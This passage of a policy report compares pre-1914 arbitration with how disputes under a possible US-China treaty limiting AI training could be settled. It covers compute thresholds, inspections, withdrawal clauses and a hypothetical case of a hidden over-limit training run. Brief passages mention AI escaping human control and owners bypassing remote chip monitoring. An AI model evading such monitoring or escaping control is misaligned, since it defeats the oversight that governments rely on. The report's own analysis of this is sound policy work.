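**Lost trade.** In *Trade and Territorial Conflict*, Simmons measured how much trade neighbouring Latin American countries lose when they dispute a border. She used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and added other likely causes. Disputes significantly reduced trade even after she accounted for threats and the use of force. Merchants may fear that the border will close, and investors may doubt that the two governments will stay on good terms. A government might therefore have a reason to settle because it cares more about having an agreed border than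 about where the border runs. However, negotiation would recover the trade just as well as arbitration.

*Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* (Simmons 2002) found that governments were more likely to commit to arbitration when domestic politics kept them from negotiating concessions. Allee and Huth (2006) tested this explanation against one based on power and one based on law. Their second article that year, *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, examined 1,490 rounds of negotiation in 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995. It found that leaders chose a legal ruling more often when they were accountable to a strong opposition and when the territory mattered a great deal to the public, because a ruling gave them political cover by letting them blame the judges for giving up land.

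However, only 30 of the 1,490 rounds, or 2 percent, led to arbitration or a court. Even if each of the 30 came from a different dispute, they would account for less than 9 percent of the disputes. With so few cases, a handful of unusual ones could change the estimates.

Gent and Shannon (2014) argue in *Bargaining power and the arbitration and adjudication of territorial claims* that governments go to court, and obey, only if they expect a ruling that reflects the balance of power. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states dispute land worth 100, the stronger one expects to win 70 of it in a war, and the war would cost each side 10. The stronger state can expect 60 from fighting, so it will reject an award worth less than that. The weaker one can expect 20, so it will tolerate any award that gives its rival up to 80. Both states therefore do better than war if the award gives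 the stronger one between 60 and 80, but the stronger one would rather fight than accept an even split.

In data on actual rulings, states were less likely to comply when the stronger side had to make the larger concessions. Britain's payment of $15.5 million to the United States after the Geneva ruling is only a partial exception. Britain had a much stronger navy, but it could not easily defend Canada, and the payment was roughly 4 percent of its government's annual revenue.

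Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *International institutions and compliance with agreements*, found that international institutions managed disputes more effectively when they used binding methods. States that belonged to the same peace-promoting institutions were also more likely to carry out agreements. It is hard to tell how much of this the institutions caused, because governments that already intend to cooperate are more likely to join them and to accept binding methods.

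Prawer argues in a doctoral thesis that the data do not support the existing explanations of how governments choose a method for handling disputes. He thinks most territorial arbitrations are better understood as attempts to manage a conflict than as attempts to end it. The Venezuelan award, which kept a border quiet for about sixty years, is a good example.

These studies are better evidence of how arbitration can work than of how often it would have worked before 1914. Great powers could still lawfully conquer territory then, and there was no standing world court. Simmons cites a finding that violence accounted for 33 percent of territorial changes before the Second World War and 16 percent afterwards, so the alternative to a settlement was different. Few of the modern disputes were between great powers, and the crises over the *Alabama*, the Dogger Bank and Casablanca were not about territory.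 Still, political cover probably worked in much the same way before 1914. Gladstone and Grant needed it in 1872, and in 1904 even the tsar, who had no parliament, needed a way to avoid humiliation.

### Why high compliance proves so little

Governments chose which disputes to submit, so the fact that none rejected a Hague award before the war does not show that they would have obeyed awards in more serious disputes. The following invented figures illustrate how misleading the record can be.

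| | Minor disputes | Grave disputes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that arose | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sent to arbitration | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Awards obeyed | 38 | 1 | 39 |

Governments here obeyed 39 of 44 awards, or 89 percent, but only one of the four awards in grave disputes. If a treaty made them arbitrate the other 36 grave disputes and they behaved as they had in those four, they would obey 9 awards and defy 27. Someone who knew only the overall rate would expect them to obey about 32.

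The overall compliance rate would still have been 86 percent if governments had defied all four awards in the grave cases, and 95 percent if they had obeyed all four. The rate is therefore almost no evidence of how governments behaved in the disputes that matter most. Only the four grave cases are useful for that, and The Hague heard only one such case, Casablanca.

By one count, Latin American governments have sent about 22 territorial disputes to arbitration since the late nineteenth century and complied in only ten or eleven. This is roughly what we would expect from the example, because these were land disputes with neighbours, which great powers seldom submitted. Other possible reasons include weaker governments and the many decades they had to change their minds.

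Selection may also make arbitrated disputes harder than average, because governments usually settle the easiest ones by negotiation. The disputes that reached tribunals were probably too difficult for ministers to settle themselves but not worth a war.

### The conditions, ranked by the evidence

Britain, the United States and Chile each limited how much they could lose before they agreed to arbitrate. Britain would not arbitrate the Venezuelan border until the fifty-year rule protected its settlers. The United States would not accept an umpire for the Alaskan border, and Chile kept its conquests out of its treaty with Argentina. Because the governments took these precautions before they knew the result, they are better evidence of which losses were tolerable than later acceptance is. It would be circular to call a loss tolerable because the government accepted it.

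1. **Both sides could afford to lose.** The evidence for this is the strongest. It fits the bargaining before the tribunals, the Austro-Hungarian refusals and the modern findings on compliance. Maine and the Beagle Channel show that governments could misjudge what they, or their voters, would put up with.
2. **War would be very costly, and at least one side had other dangers to face.** Britain in 1871 and 1896, and Russia in 1904, are good examples. The condition was clearly not sufficient, since Austria-Hungary accepted a terrible risk in 1914.
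3. **Leaders needed political cover.** Both the modern data and several of the older cases support this. But domestic pressure could also make a government reject an award, as in the United States in 1832.
4. **The parties could agree on who would decide.** A deadlock over judges could stop an arbitration, so this was a practical necessity. It is weaker as a cause, because governments that wanted a settlement generally found someone, and Britain and the United States did without neutrals in 1903.
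5. **The governments were on good terms.** This probably made arbitration more frequent and less bitter. The Dogger Bank, Casablanca and Andes cases show that it was not essential.
6. **The law was clear.** There is little evidence that this made governments more willing to arbitrate. They could write their own rules, as they did for the *Alabama* claims, or let arbitrators find a compromise, as in the Andes.
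7. **The countries shared a race or similar institutions.** The evidence comes almost entirely from one pair of countries, which had fought each other twice. Germany and France arbitrated over Casablanca without any such feeling.

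## Could those conditions hold for disputes over AI?

These conditions could hold for some disputes over AI, mainly narrow ones about facts. Arbitrators could decide whether a laboratory had broken an agreed limit more easily than they could decide what the limit should be. But the United States and China have no binding agreement on AI that a tribunal could apply, and in the most serious disputes either country might fear losing much more than money.

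### Where the United States and China stand

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The American one uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", and promises the next meeting "by" November, while the Chinese one has "in" November.

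US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the plan in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

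Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said, more generally, that AI must always remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. The wording is very loose, since a general who approves a computer's long list of targets without reading it is "involved" in some sense.

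It is unclear whether the two governments held a separate round of the dialogue in November or, if they did, what it produced. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article about what the talks should cover next, still described the round as due that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation there may have replaced that round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

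If both consented, the two countries could already arbitrate some claims, such as one for damage from a cyberattack, under general international law. But no treaty limiting AI exists for a tribunal to interpret.

### How a draft treaty would settle disputes

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full treaty text. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since by the paper's figures DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about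 4 × 10²⁴.

A technical body would monitor the chips, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Article XI sets out how to handle a dispute:

1. A government with a concern notifies the government it suspects, along with the council and the agreement's director-general. The suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself.
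2. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining government can ask the council to help adjudicate. The council can share information, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The complaining government can also request a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site at short notice.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

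Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Convention gives a government ten days to answer a request for clarification, and they halved that because digital developments spread quickly. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before attacking, though they admit no agreement can guarantee this.

Article XI is closer to supervised negotiation than to arbitration, because the council consists of governments and the article provides for no outside judges. The Chemical Weapons Convention at least mentions the International Court of Justice as an option.

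The draft is also weaker than its model on inspections. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The draft instead requires its council to approve an inspection by consensus. Unless the accused government has to recuse itself, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, much as either side could halt the Jay Treaty's debts commission by staying away.

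Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what would keep governments in such an agreement and how they would leave it. Finke assumes that members cannot remotely shut down one another's AI. Great powers would then face only minor material penalties for cheating, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, but it is uncertain whether they will.

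None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed stated conditions that would end the whole agreement. For AI, Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, while a new organization works out when it would be safe to relax them. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

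A withdrawal clause like this would resemble the old vital-interests exception, because each government could decide for itself which circumstances were extraordinary. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but leaves open how an AI treaty would handle a disputed withdrawal. This gap is serious because a government accused of cheating could give notice of withdrawal while its case was pending.

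### The old conditions, applied to AI

Scher and colleagues compare their draft mostly with arms-control treaties. The comparisons below with the arbitrations of 1794–1914 are this report's inferences from those cases, not claims made by Scher and colleagues or by Finke. The entries in the table are rough judgments.

| Condition | Damage from an AI incident | Breach of a training limit | Demand for a new limit |
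|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed rules | Partly | Yes, if a treaty sets a number | No |
| Losses that money can repair | Often | Only some | Rarely |
| Facts outsiders can check | Sometimes | Yes, with monitoring | Mostly predictions |
| Acceptable neutral judges | Probably | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Time to deliberate | Usually | Only if the work stops meanwhile | Little |
| Stable balance of power | Less important | No | No |
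| Consent at home | Plausible | Uncertain | Doubtful |

The two governments still have to agree on basic terms. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), lists possible subjects for the November talks, including what counts as a "major risk", which incidents governments must report, and what should happen if they don't. The account is linked to Chinese state television, so the list may reflect official thinking. Arbitration could still work without existing rules, because Britain and the United States wrote their own for the *Alabama* claims. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would be far more precise than the "due diligence" those rules required. The draft treaty's restriction on research that would "materially advance toward ASI" would be much harder to apply, since researchers often cannot tell where a result will lead.

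A bigger problem is that money could not settle some disputes over AI. Britain could settle the *Alabama* dispute by paying for ships that had already been sunk, and a government could likewise pay for the damage from a cyberattack. But payment would not undo an illegal training run, because the model would still exist. A tribunal could order the laboratory to delete it, but the laboratory would have trouble proving that it had kept no copy. If the model gave one country a decisive military advantage, or escaped human control, no payment would be enough compensation.

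Outsiders could check some of the facts. Scher and colleagues argue that frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors could monitor by using cameras, measuring power and rerunning declared computations. However, they think chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so either inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off. They also think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is being used for dangerous research. The admirals in the Dogger Bank inquiry studied about ten minutes of shooting, with witnesses on both sides. Investigators of a training run would instead depend heavily on records that the accused company controlled and wanted to keep secret.

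Neutral judges would be hard to find. Italy, Switzerland and Brazil had little at stake in the *Alabama* case, but no country would be indifferent to a technology that might threaten everyone. Many AI experts work for American or Chinese companies. Still, governments before 1914 usually found judges when they wanted a settlement. A panel could combine lawyers from other countries with technical experts whom either side could reject.

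The old tribunals were slow by comparison. The Dogger Bank, Casablanca and Geneva cases each took between four and nine months, so under Finke's notice period a government could leave the treaty before judges working at that pace had finished. Faster rulings would help, but stopping the disputed activity while the judges work would probably help more. Britain and the United States did this in part in 1891, when they restricted sealing while they negotiated the arbitration. The draft treaty usefully requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body cannot be confident that the chips are doing only permitted work. The treaty's members could repay owners for any money lost in a mistaken shutdown.

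The balance of power in AI is unstable. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and in November Bessent called keeping that lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Modern territorial disputes suggest that governments obey rulings more readily when they reflect the balance of power. In AI, that balance could shift between the complaint and the award. Instability can also give governments a reason to settle, as it did for Chile and Argentina in 1902. But a country outside an AI treaty could end it by catching up, much as Brazil's new warships ended the naval limits between Chile and Argentina.

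To win consent at home, an American treaty would need the two-thirds Senate vote that the 1897 treaty with Britain failed to get. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that there is little data for most countries. China's leaders face no comparable vote, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into sensitive data centers, and their security services would probably object.

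### A hypothetical case

In this invented example, countries A and B have joined a treaty with the 10²⁴ limit but lighter monitoring than the draft requires. A private laboratory in A has 1,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform about 3.5 × 10²² a day, so a training run would reach the limit on its 29th day.

The laboratory reports a 25-day training run of about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, which is legal. But B has evidence that the data center drew full power for 75 days. If the chips were training a single model all that time, they performed about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than two and a half times the limit. A answers that the chips spent the other 50 days running an older model for customers.

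**A fact-finding inquiry** would address this disagreement directly. Experts could examine the chips' logs and the customer records, repeat part of the computation, and perhaps report within weeks. Because their report would not bind A, A might let them in more readily than it would accept a trial, but it could also accept the report and still let the laboratory keep the model.

In **a due-diligence claim**, the judges would decide whether A had taken reasonable care to prevent the breach, for example by checking the laboratory's reports and acting when B warned it. If they followed the Geneva award, they would expect more care from A because the danger was so great, and would not accept weak laws as an excuse. A could lose without anyone accusing its leaders of cheating, which would give them some political cover.

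If the laboratory had deceived its regulators, A might not be at fault and could win the case, but the illegal model would still exist. The treaty would therefore need a separate duty to surrender or destroy such a model, whoever was to blame. The draft treaty already goes beyond due diligence for prohibited research, which it requires governments to prevent, not just try to prevent.

**A tribunal that sets new limits** would be the riskiest choice. Suppose the inquiry clears the laboratory but finds that a new training method has made its legal model as capable as an illegal one, and B asks the tribunal for a lower limit. The judges would have to predict what future models could do, as the fur-seal arbitrators had to predict how hunters would behave. If they set the limit too high, A could defend whatever the award allowed as its legal right, as Britain did for its sealers.

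A standing technical body could correct its mistakes sooner. Scher and colleagues propose one that could update definitions and methods, subject to the council's veto. Amending the treaty itself would require consensus on the council, so one great power could still block any change that needed an amendment.

The most workable approach is probably to hold an inquiry first, with the disputed chips switched off, and then bring a due-diligence claim if the inquiry finds a breach. Questions about new limits should go to the technical body.

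### Optimism and doubt

Losing a case under an AI treaty might harm a government less than it seems. If both countries believed that models above the limit could escape human control, a ruling against one of them would only stop a project that it already considered too dangerous. Finke makes a related argument that governments negotiating a treaty should care less about protecting their sovereignty the more strongly they believe in the danger. Fear of nuclear war led governments to accept unprecedented international inspections.

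In the Dogger Bank crisis, the mere promise of an inquiry helped two bitter rivals step back from war, which is another reason for hope. The new incident channel could develop into a similar means of inquiry, because governments that report incidents to each other will eventually want a way to check the reports.

The main reason for doubt is that a government may stop believing in the danger. A country close to a decisive lead would be tempted to believe it could control the model. Concern for its reputation would restrain it less if it expected to have little need for partners soon. It might then act like Austria-Hungary in 1914, which wanted something no tribunal could give it. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

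The doubts are more convincing for training limits at present, since neither government has accepted any. The prospects are better for accidents. If a company's AI agent in one country damaged hospital computers in the other, neither government would have gained from the harm, and money could repair much of it. The two might well agree to a joint inquiry. But such an agreement would be weak evidence that they would accept a judgment about a model that one of them expected to give it a lasting advantage.
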